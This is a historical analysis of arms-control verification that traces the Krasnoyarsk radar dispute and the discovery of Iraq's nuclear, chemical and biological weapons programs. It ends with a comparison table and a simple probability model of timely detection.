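The radar's design and location were both evidence against the Soviet claim that it was for space tracking. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, the same angle that the National Photographic Interpretation Center found on the known early-warning radars. An older Soviet satellite-tracking radar of this size had antennas at four different angles, from 20 to 80 degrees, so that together they could follow an object across the sky. The radar near Krasnoyarsk also resembled four other new Soviet radars that the interpreters had assessed as early-warning radars, and it faced the only direction from which the Soviet Union still lacked radar warning.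 In the newspaper article *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a senior State Department official rejected the Soviet explanation, saying that the radar was the wrong type for space tracking and in the wrong place.

*U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* (Gelb, 1985), published in the *New York Times* in March, reported that some British and American intelligence experts were questioning the charge of a violation. The Soviet claim was partly true. Podvig thinks the radar would certainly have tracked satellites as well, but that its type made it an early-warning radar under the treaty.

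The suspicion that the radar would direct a missile defense was harder to settle. Within weeks of the discovery, The Wall Street Journal's *Soviet ABM Breakout* (1983) cited the site's closeness to Soviet missile fields and argued that the United States should consider a missile defense of its own. In 1988 twenty senators added that, by their calculation, the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defense. They also thought that building it so far inland gave the Soviets at least six minutes less warning, a strange choice if the radar was meant for warning.

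But an inland site was also cheaper. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that such radars were large fixed installations, open to direct attack and possibly to "blackout", the disturbance that nuclear explosions cause in radar signals. He added that analysts disagreed about how well the radars would serve a missile defense. The radar's wavelength was a further drawback for missile defense, because a longer wavelength helps detect distant missiles but gives less accurate tracks and is more vulnerable to blackout. Podvig gives 1.5 to 2 meters for radars of this type and about 0.1 meters for two of the radars that supported Moscow's missile defense.

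Lawrence Gershwin, another CIA official quoted by Gordon, made a better case for concern. He said the radar did not have to direct interceptors itself, because it could pass its tracks to radars that did. But he cautioned that this did not show the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defense. Lewis thought such a system might survive long enough to protect some Soviet missile bases, though not cities.

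In early September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for members of Congress, journalists and an American scientist to visit the site. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, recounts that they took over a thousand photographs and an hour of video without interference. They found poorly made, largely empty buildings with windows on most floors. The radar depended on outside power and had no protection against nuclear blast. The legal question depended on the radar's location and orientation, which satellite photographs had already shown. But the visit made it much less plausible that the radar was meant for fighting a nuclear war, and showed that it was still years from operation in 1987, when American officials had expected it to start working.

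Hoffman also describes a CIA paper from June 1986, partly released in 2000. In it, analysts concluded that the radar was meant to close the last gap in early-warning coverage and that the Soviets chose the site because it was cheaper and nearer to transport. Accounts by Soviet insiders later supported the analysts' view.

### What Soviet leaders knew

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979, as part of a plan to modernize its whole early-warning network. Podvig writes that the Soviets hoped to avoid conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-tracking radar.

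In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the American analyst Michael Krepon quotes two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, on how the Soviet Union chose the site. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in a brutal climate with no infrastructure. After much internal debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff decided the matter in favor of the inland site, mainly because it would cost less. According to the two experts, nobody imagined it would cause such serious political trouble. Ustinov and his generals apparently understood the treaty well enough to prepare a cover story, but they misjudged how the United States would react.

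By December 1986, at least one Soviet official had admitted the violation in writing. Katayev (1986) wrote in a reference note for his superiors in the Communist Party's defense department that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, because its antenna faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials continued to say publicly that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the leadership had needed some time to learn the whole truth about the station. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum about it on 21 November 1987. In that memorandum, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, he and five other officials described the radar as the subject of an American accusation and discussed what the Soviet Union might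 get in return for giving it up, but they did not admit a violation. The memorandum shows that Shevardnadze knew about the dispute in detail, but not that anyone had told him the accusation was correct. Still, a year after Katayev's note, he could easily have found out.

### Six years from detection to remedy

Gertz (1985) reported in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* that in 1983, soon after the discovery, the United States had asked the Soviet Union to stop construction. American officials made the request in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments privately discussed compliance with the treaty. The Soviets kept building for four more years.

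In October 1985 the Soviets offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States gave up two radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. They argued that these broke the treaty's ban on new early-warning radars outside national territory. The United States replied that it was only modernizing old stations. The complaint had some merit, but the exchange would have rewarded the Soviets for building the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Reagan administration rejected the offer.

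On 23 October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept nothing less than dismantlement. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, took the same position in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*, arguing that even a complete freeze would not correct the violation.

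In July 1988 Reagan's advisers met to decide whether to call the radar a "material breach", a term in international law for the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Calling it one would have allowed the United States to suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. According to Powell's staff paper, most officials thought the radar met the definition because the work already done had reduced the warning time the treaty was meant to provide. A minority disagreed, partly because the United States had known about the radar for years and the Soviets appeared to have stopped work.

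Supporters of the declaration argued that if the administration would not act on so clear a violation, later administrations were unlikely to act on less obvious ones. They also warned that while the buildings stood, the Soviets could quickly install equipment in them. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* listed the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as supporters.

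The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were opposed. They argued that the United States had no project that required it to break the treaty, while the Soviets could build a nationwide defense fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed. Powell's paper added that a declaration with no action behind it might look weak to Moscow, and that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. This was probably the better argument, because suspending the treaty would have removed the legal limits that made the radar a violation and left the Soviets with no reason to demolish it.

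Reagan compromised by making the radar the main American topic at the treaty review in Geneva that August and telling the Pentagon to study possible responses. The review ended on 31 August without agreement, and the American delegation declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviets demolished the radar.

The Soviets, meanwhile, were trying to get something in return for giving up the radar. The November 1987 memorandum had suggested, as a last resort, offering to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. In July 1988 the Soviets publicly made a similar offer. The Reagan administration was then claiming that the treaty allowed it to test new kinds of missile defense, such as lasers in space, and the Soviets wanted a promise that would rule out such tests. Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief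 arms control expert, presented the offer, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. He still maintained that the station was designed to track "space objects". Gorbachev later proposed turning the station into an international center for space research.

Washington rejected these offers too. In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he called "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids," was an open breach of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

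Work on the radar stopped only four years and three months after the satellite photograph, and the Soviets promised to dismantle it six years and two months after the photograph. In February 1990 American officials reported that dismantling still had not begun, though a large crane had reportedly arrived. They wanted the demolition to be so thorough that the Soviets would need years to build such a radar again, which would restore the lead time that the treaty's limits were meant to guarantee. Podvig lists the radar as dismantled after 1989.

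### What the delay cost

The radar's military effect was small. In early 1985 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, and the Pentagon had not decided whether to seek money for countermeasures such as decoy warheads. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that even if the charges were true, one large and vulnerable radar would matter little while the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines.

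Even a finished radar might have done little for the Soviets. Podvig judges that the gap it was meant to fill never posed a serious risk. Only C-4 missiles launched from submarines in the Pacific could have exploited it, and they were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Lewis thought in 1985 that the more accurate D-5 missile, then in development, would give Soviet planners more reason to worry.

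But the harm was small in large part because the Soviets fell behind schedule. If the radar had been ready in 1987, as American officials expected, the halt that October would have come at about the time it started working, or later. By their estimate, the United States had found the violation four years before the radar was due to operate, yet failed to get construction stopped in that time. When construction did stop, the outer structure was largely complete and only the equipment remained to be installed.

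The political damage is harder to measure. The radar gave opponents of arms control their clearest example of Soviet cheating. In 1985 Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the administration on arms control, said the United States had "no business" negotiating new agreements until it had a responsible policy on violations of existing ones. The radar also became an obstacle to the treaty on long-range weapons that both governments wanted, but it probably accounts for only part of the delay. Disputes over American missile defense plans were also holding up that treaty, and the two governments signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing.

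The United States might have shortened the dispute by accepting the Soviet offer of October 1985, which would have stopped construction two years earlier but required giving up two American radars that helped to warn of a Soviet attack. It refused, and waited until the Soviets gave up the radar for nothing. According to Krepon, they finally did so because Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty reducing long-range weapons, and the radar stood in the way. American persistence made this clear to him, but it had achieved little with his predecessors, who were less interested in an agreement. In 1983 nobody in Washington could have known that such a leader would come to power before the radar was finished.

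## Iraq's weapons programs before 1991

American analysts recognized the structure near Krasnoyarsk as a radar as soon as they saw a photograph of it. Iraq also built its main plant for making bomb material in the open, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. But foreign governments did not understand its purpose until after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in the Gulf War of early 1991.

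The cease-fire terms then gave inspectors unprecedented access. In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the means of making them, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the chemical, biological and missile inspections.

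### What safeguards covered

Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site.

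The inspectors measured only the material that Iraq reported, so their accounts would balance even if a plant ran on unreported material. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore.

*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by the postwar inspectors Davis and Kay, defends the IAEA on the grounds that safeguards did not cover whole facilities. The agency could have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country, and no treaty member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied evidence to justify one. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Kay had been the IAEA's director of evaluation, so he was not a neutral judge, but the limits he describes were real.

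Iraq did forbidden work at Tuwaitha, inside the same fence as the reactors under inspection. Its engineers built several generations of enrichment equipment there during the 1980s. They also secretly loaded uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display, irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor and extracted about three grams of plutonium. They got another three grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Iraq made all of this plutonium in a reactor that inspectors visited regularly, though the total was only about a thousandth of what a bomb needs.

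### A method thought obsolete

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a large French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. A reactor can make plutonium, one of the two usual bomb materials. After the attack Iraq turned to the other, highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but bomb designers generally want about 90 percent. From 1982 Iraqi scientists explored five ways of enriching uranium and came to rely mainly on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which sorts atoms by weight.

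1. Chemists convert uranium into a salt, uranium tetrachloride.

2. Inside a vacuum chamber, an ion source vaporizes the salt and removes an electron from each uranium atom, which leaves the atom electrically charged.

3. A high voltage, about 35,000 volts in Iraq's machines, accelerates the charged atoms into a beam.

4. A large magnet bends the beam into an arc. For atoms of equal charge and energy, the radius of the arc is proportional to the square root of their mass. Uranium-235 is about 1.3 percent lighter than the common uranium-238, so its arc is about 0.6 percent tighter. On an arc with a radius of one meter, as in Iraq's larger machines, that is a difference of about six millimeters.

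5. Separate pockets catch the two isotopes. Operators then stop the machine, open it and recover the uranium chemically.

6. The product of the first pass is usually not rich enough for a bomb, so chemists turn it back into the salt and send it through a second, smaller separator.

The process is simple but very slow. A beam of 150 milliamperes, Iraq's design goal, carries only about a quarter of a gram of uranium-235 a day. One beam running continuously would take about 180 years to deliver 15 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. Iraq therefore designed the main hall at Tarmiya for 70 large separators, each with more than one ion source.

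The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium during the Second World War. It had serious trouble scaling them up and abandoned them once another process, gaseous diffusion, was working. Calutrons also used enormous amounts of electricity. According to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA findings by the Federation of American Scientists, enriching a gram of uranium for power-station fuel this way takes five times as much energy as the station would get out of it. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked the possibility that a country might use calutrons to enrich uranium for bombs. Davis and Kay call this a major error, and recall that some experts found the idea hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to uncover the program.

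But cost matters less to a government that wants a bomb than to a power company. Iraq had cheap electricity and large hydroelectric plants that were often idle. Its engineers began with unclassified American data from the 1940s and added microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-controlled manufacturing. This let them design separators to run more than half the time. Thorne likewise argues, against people who dismissed the process as obsolete, that 46 years of progress in computers and particle accelerators had made it much more practical.

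The method also left few traces in trade. Any research laboratory could buy the machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics without an export license. The magnets needed iron cores too large for Iraq to cast, so the State Electric Establishment ordered rough castings from a European foundry, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining, which would have revealed the cores' purpose. A finished magnet was about 5.5 meters across and weighed over 50 tons. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of these purchases alone should have alerted intelligence agencies. The quantity probably could have alerted them, but only if someone had been adding up the purchases with calutrons in mind.

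Iraq's smaller centrifuge program was easier to detect because it needed special steel and precision machines, which Western governments controlled. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotopes. Iraq still obtained plenty of both the steel and the machines through middlemen, and one machine arrived with fixtures made for centrifuge work. Western suppliers and licensing officials had the evidence but failed to act on it.

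### What intelligence knew and what bombing missed

Before the war, newspapers had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no firm information. When the agency set up a team in April 1991 for the postwar inspections, the lead it received from governments was about a suspected centrifuge program. The governments had correctly guessed what Iraq wanted but had missed the main way it was trying to get it.

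Tarmiya was hard to interpret from above. It had none of the air defenses or multiple fences that would have marked a sensitive military site, although inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding district was a closed military zone. During the war, American analysts listed it as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the air campaign, a pilot diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. This convinced the coalition that the plant was important. Large raids destroyed it and an identical complex, still unfinished, at Al Sharqat in northern Iraq.

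Thorne writes that bombs had struck every important building at Tuwaitha dead center. But the program's records, its trained staff and much of its equipment survived. The Iraqis buried magnets and other machinery in the desert. They also tried to blow up some of the magnets to keep inspectors from finding them, but the metal was too thick. The coalition had badly damaged the facilities for an enrichment method that it still did not know Iraq was using.

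### How inspectors uncovered the program

Iraq's first declarations were of little help. The one of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out every enrichment plant and weapons development site, according to the FAS digest *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. The first inspection team arrived on 14 May and found that, after the bombing, someone had wrecked certain buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere over the remains. Iraq described Tarmiya as an electrical transformer factory, but the inspectors noticed that the site drew far more power than such a factory would need.

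A defector who fled Iraq during the inspectors' visit claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project. Veterans of the American calutron program then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped work out what the buildings were for. At about the same time, reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the inspectors had gone, Iraqis near Tuwaitha dug up large metal discs, which turned out to be parts of magnets.

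On 23 June a second team tried to see this equipment at a military camp at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and the camp was empty when they got in. On 28 June the inspectors appeared without warning at another camp, near Fallujah. While guards argued with them at the gate, team members climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving from the back. Other inspectors made a 30-kilometer detour, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets, although Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them. Davis and Kay believe this was the first successful surprise on-site inspection in history.

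On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening further measures, Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium by three methods, but it still denied trying to make a bomb. At dawn on 23 and 24 September, acting on intelligence, a team of 45 led by Kay entered two buildings in Baghdad and found the weapons program's papers. They included design calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material from all sides, and a progress report on the device that starts the chain reaction. One of the buildings was across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months.

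Iraqi officials took most of the first day's documents, kept them for about six hours and, by their own later account, removed those of the weapons design group. On the second day they stopped the team in a parking lot and held it there for four days, until both sides agreed on a compromise. The inspectors read some of the papers to headquarters over a satellite telephone, and about 70,000 pages eventually reached the IAEA in Vienna. In mid-October Iraq admitted to research on nuclear weapons. A week later it admitted that Al Atheer, which it had presented as a materials research center, was also built to develop and produce them. Iraqi soldiers blew up its production buildings under UN supervision the next year.

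Kay told the U.S. Senate in October 1991 that the program had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. He and Davis put its cost at perhaps 5 to 10 billion dollars. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, counts 34 IAEA teams and 573 site inspections between May 1991 and July 1997.

Each source of information depended on the others. The defector's story would have been hard to believe without the photographs of Tarmiya, and reconnaissance could track the magnets but not prove what they were. Neither would have been enough without inspectors who could demand entry, and Iraq had accepted those inspectors only because it had lost the Gulf War.

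### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Tarmiya had made very little enriched uranium. Iraq declared about 600 grams, enriched to an average of 4 percent and containing about 24 grams of uranium-235. It had enriched less than a gram to above 10 percent in these machines. The IAEA later found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material of any kind.

The plant was still growing when the war began. Of the 70 planned separators, 8 were running and workers were assembling 17 more. Davis and Kay's article opens with the estimate that the factory put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but they do not derive it. Their other figures make it plausible under favorable conditions. At design performance, all 70 separators would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. The 25 running or being assembled would have made roughly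 5 to 11 kilograms a year, so they would have needed between 17 and 34 months to make 15 kilograms.

But the separators performed far below their design. In one that Davis and Kay describe, the ion sources were approaching two-thirds of the intended current and ran 15 to 25 percent of the time instead of 55, so it produced about a quarter of what the engineers had planned. Nobody had yet tested the second-stage machine. The estimate of 18 to 30 months is therefore closer to a best case for Iraq than to a forecast.

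Other estimates covered how long Iraq would have needed to build a working bomb. In April 1992, weapons designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia reviewed the captured documents at the IAEA's request. According to FAS, they reportedly concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a bomb for at least three years. The IAEA thought a first device made with Iraq's own uranium could not have been ready before late 1992.

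Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear program during production, after a war fought over Kuwait and before Iraq had a weapon to deploy. It is doubtful that deployment would have exposed the program in time. The IAEA thought that if Iraq meant to build a small arsenal before testing a bomb, it would not have needed to show that it could deliver one until 1994. By then, foreign governments would have faced several bombs.

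### The plan to use safeguarded fuel

Iraq also had a faster way to make a bomb, using uranium that inspectors already knew about. The research reactors at Tuwaitha used highly enriched fuel supplied by the Soviet Union and France. The unused fuel contained about 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235, most of it in assemblies enriched to 80 percent. Another 35.6 kilograms was in fuel that had already been in a reactor, which made it radioactive and slower to process.

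In late summer 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to turn this fuel into a weapon. Chemists would dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium, a specially built set of 50 centrifuges would enrich part of it further, and metallurgists would convert it to metal. If everything worked, Iraq would have had enough uranium for one low-yield bomb by the end of 1991, though its scientists did not expect to assemble the device before the end of 1992. By January 1991 they were ready to begin extracting the uranium, but bombing then destroyed the processing equipment at Tuwaitha.

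The old safeguards might have caught this plan, because the IAEA kept records of the fuel. With two inspections a year, at least one would normally have been due before Iraq finished converting the fuel, and inspectors would have found it missing. But a government preparing for war might have turned them away, and even a successful inspection would have left only months to respond. Iraq disclosed the plan in August 1995, when, according to the IAEA, it invited a delegation to Baghdad to receive information it had been withholding.

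### Chemical weapons, exposed by use

Iraq's chemical weapons came to light much earlier because its army used them. On 3 November 1983, three years into the war between the two countries, Iran told the United Nations that Iraq was attacking its troops with chemicals. The Secretary-General sent specialists, and the United Nations published their findings in *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984). SIPRI says in a fact sheet that one of the attacks Iran reported was conclusively verified and that the team identified two poison gases in its samples.

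Iraq's use of chemical weapons left evidence that was hard to hide, including wounded soldiers, weapon fragments and contaminated ground. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Iraq had joined in 1931, bans using poison gas in war but not making it, so there was no violation to detect until Iraq used these weapons.

Detection did not stop the attacks. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons, and some governments restricted exports of the ingredients. But a UN mission in 1986 found Iraq using the weapons on a larger scale than before, and another in 1988 found that the attacks were continuing. Iraq was gaining a military advantage, and no government was willing to impose a penalty large enough to outweigh it.

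Iran's complaints could expose only the gases that Iraq fired at its soldiers. Iraq was also making VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, which it kept in reserve. In March 1995 Iraq claimed to have worked on VX only in a laboratory, between April 1987 and September 1988. Five months later inspectors obtained documents indicating that the work had begun by May 1985 and continued until December 1990. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

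### Biological weapons, deployed but unseen

The clearest case of deployment that went unnoticed involved biological weapons. Iraq had signed the 1972 convention banning them but did not ratify it until June 1991. Iraq later said that its scientists began producing botulinum toxin and anthrax for weapons in the spring of 1989 at Al Hakam, a plant built for the purpose. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, they sped up production and took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine factory to make more toxin.

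In December 1990, workers at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, began filling munitions with biological agents. According to the 1995 UN report, Iraq declared that they filled 100 bombs with botulinum toxin, 50 with anthrax and 16 with aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. It also declared 25 filled warheads for Al Hussein missiles: 13 with botulinum toxin, 10 with anthrax and 2 with aflatoxin. In early January 1991 the army moved these weapons to four locations, where they remained throughout the war.

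A later count in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities* lists 7 aflatoxin bombs instead of 16, which reduces the total number of bombs from 166 to 157. UNSCOM was also using the lower total by 1999. The number of warheads stayed at 25, but Iraq changed its account of their contents. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war, records that Iraq declared 5 anthrax and 16 botulinum warheads, and that a senior official then swapped the two figures.

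Physical evidence supports the claim that Iraq filled at least some of these weapons. In February 2003 inspectors watched Iraqis dig up bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. UNMOVIC (2004), the report of the commission that succeeded UNSCOM, states that eight were intact and that liquid from two of them contained fragments of anthrax DNA. The deployment to four sites is less certain, because UNSCOM warned in 1995 that it had not verified Iraq's account. Still, Iraq had spent more than four years denying that it had such weapons, and it had little to gain by inventing a deployment.

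Coalition aircraft were flying over Iraq throughout this period, but an aerial photograph cannot show what is inside a bomb. Iraq could fill the same types of munitions with chemical or biological agents, and until 1995 it declared the biological ones as chemical. The biological program was also small. About 10 people worked on it at the end of 1985, and about 18 after it moved to a new site in 1987. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* estimates that it cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for chemical weapons. Much of the equipment came from civilian laboratories. The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* reports that Al Hakam looked innocuous and that the coalition did not bomb it.

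As late as March 1995 Iraq maintained that its biological work had never gone beyond defensive research by a staff of ten. UNSCOM did not believe this, partly because Iraq could not account for large quantities of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents for offensive use but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraqi officials admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and warheads with the agents, and blamed Kamel for hiding this. They also directed the inspectors to his farm, where a locked chicken house held over half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear program.

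UNSCOM's work therefore deserves much of the credit for the first admission, but the second admission, which disclosed the deployment, came only after the defection. By then, more than four and a half years had passed since the army moved the weapons into place. Iraqi officials also told UNSCOM that commanders had advance authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. The coalition had fought the war without knowing that Iraq had filled biological warheads.

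### Environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol

Once the IAEA understood what it had missed, it became willing to use information from national intelligence services, and in 1992 its governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections at undeclared sites.

The IAEA also adopted environmental sampling. Enrichment and reprocessing plants release tiny particles that settle on walls, machines and the surrounding ground. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. Natural uranium has nearly the same proportion of uranium-235 everywhere, so a particle with 4 percent shows that somebody has handled enriched uranium, even if the equipment is gone. In Iraq the IAEA combined swipes with samples of water, plants and air. Routine swipes at Tuwaitha in the 1980s might well have exposed the early separators, since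 Iraq tested them there and inspectors were already visiting the site.

The larger legal change came in May 1997, when the board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare its nuclear material and much else, including its uranium mines, its fuel research, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They may also take samples at other locations to check for undeclared activity.

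These rules would have made it harder to hide forbidden work at Tuwaitha, but at Tarmiya inspectors would still have needed a reason to ask about one supposed transformer factory among many industrial sites. The protocol is also voluntary, and swipes may pick up no uranium at a weapons design center that holds no nuclear material.

UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) notes that in 1991 no international system of on-site inspection existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention created one for chemical weapons when it took effect in 1997, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has none.

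### The overestimate of 2003

After 1995 governments and inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM judged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it during the commission's first four years. The commission had to withdraw earlier favorable conclusions that it had reached mostly by accepting Iraq's declarations.

Iraq had also made its weapons hard to account for. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of them without the international witnesses that Resolution 687 required. Some of the remains were too badly damaged to count, and Iraq claimed it no longer had the records. UNSCOM could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas or for about 500 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed. In July 1998 inspectors briefly saw an Iraqi document indicating that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in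 the 1980s than it had declared, but officials took the document away from them.

The next month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that it still had forbidden weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the evidence. Requiring Iraq to provide the proof was a fair way to judge whether it had complied with the resolution, but it could not establish whether the weapons existed, because Iraq might have hidden a missing shell or destroyed it without keeping a record.

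Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002, before they returned, the CIA published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which stated that Iraq had "begun renewed production" of chemical agents and had probably stockpiled a few hundred tons. The paper also calculated how much bomb material Iraq could make with centrifuges built from aluminum tubes of the size it was trying to buy. After inspections resumed, the IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets.

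Iraq claimed to have made 75 chemical and biological missile warheads, and UNSCOM verified that 73 to 75 had been destroyed. But the Arms Control Association reports that UNMOVIC was still uncertain what the warheads had contained, because Iraq had lied about them so often. UNMOVIC completed *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a 173-page working document, on 6 March 2003. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq two weeks later.

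The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. The few chemical munitions found there dated from before the 1991 war. Governments had missed much of what Iraq was building before that war because they did not expect it, but by 2003 they expected to find weapons and treated gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of them.

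## How much a second chance adds

The table compares the three cases. Iraq's nuclear and biological programs have separate columns because they came to light four years apart and in different ways.

| | Cuba | Krasnoyarsk | Iraq, nuclear | Iraq, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the work went unseen | From spring to October 1962, including 35 to 37 days after the first missiles arrived | One to two and a half years | About nine years for the main enrichment program | About six years after production began |
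| What revealed it | U-2 photographs, after refugees and an agent pointed to the area | A routine satellite sweep | Postwar inspectors, a defector and reconnaissance photographs | Inspectors' questions about missing growth medium, then a defection |
| Warning time left | Six days until the first regiment was ready, about a month until the full force was | Four years by the American forecast, about seven at the pace of the Pechora radar | More than a year before a first bomb, if war had not stopped the work | None, since the army had already put the weapons in place |
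| Time to remedy | Two weeks to a promise of withdrawal, seven until the last warheads left | Over four years to a halt, over six to a promise of dismantlement | Bombing halted most of the work before detection; demolition of the weapons center followed in 1992 | Iraq says it destroyed the weapons in 1991, four years before admitting to them |
| What stayed hidden | The nuclear warheads, and the true number of troops | Why the Soviets had chosen an illegal site | The plan to use safeguarded fuel, until 1995 | How many weapons Iraq had filled, and with what |

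In Cuba and near Krasnoyarsk, the remedy took longer than the shortest estimate of the warning time. The United States still succeeded because a single regiment and an unfinished radar were of little use to the Soviets.

### Why a program missed once is harder to catch

Suppose that monitors detect a violator's production with probability p1. If they miss it, they detect the program at deployment with probability p2, and a share q of these late detections comes early enough for an effective response. The chance of timely detection is then

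p1 + (1 − p1) × p2 × q.

The formula assumes that every detection during production is timely, which is optimistic. Also, p2 must be the chance of catching, at deployment, a program that was missed during production. This equals the chance of catching any program at deployment only if the missed programs are no harder to catch than the rest. They are usually harder to catch, because whatever hid them during production tends to keep hiding them.

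An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Half of all violators are careless, and monitors detect them with probability 0.9 in production and 0.95 at deployment. The other half are careful, and the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. The results for 2,000 violators are as follows.

| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Detected in production | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
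| Missed in production | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Detected at deployment after a miss | 95 | 270 | 365 |
| Never detected | 5 | 630 | 635 |

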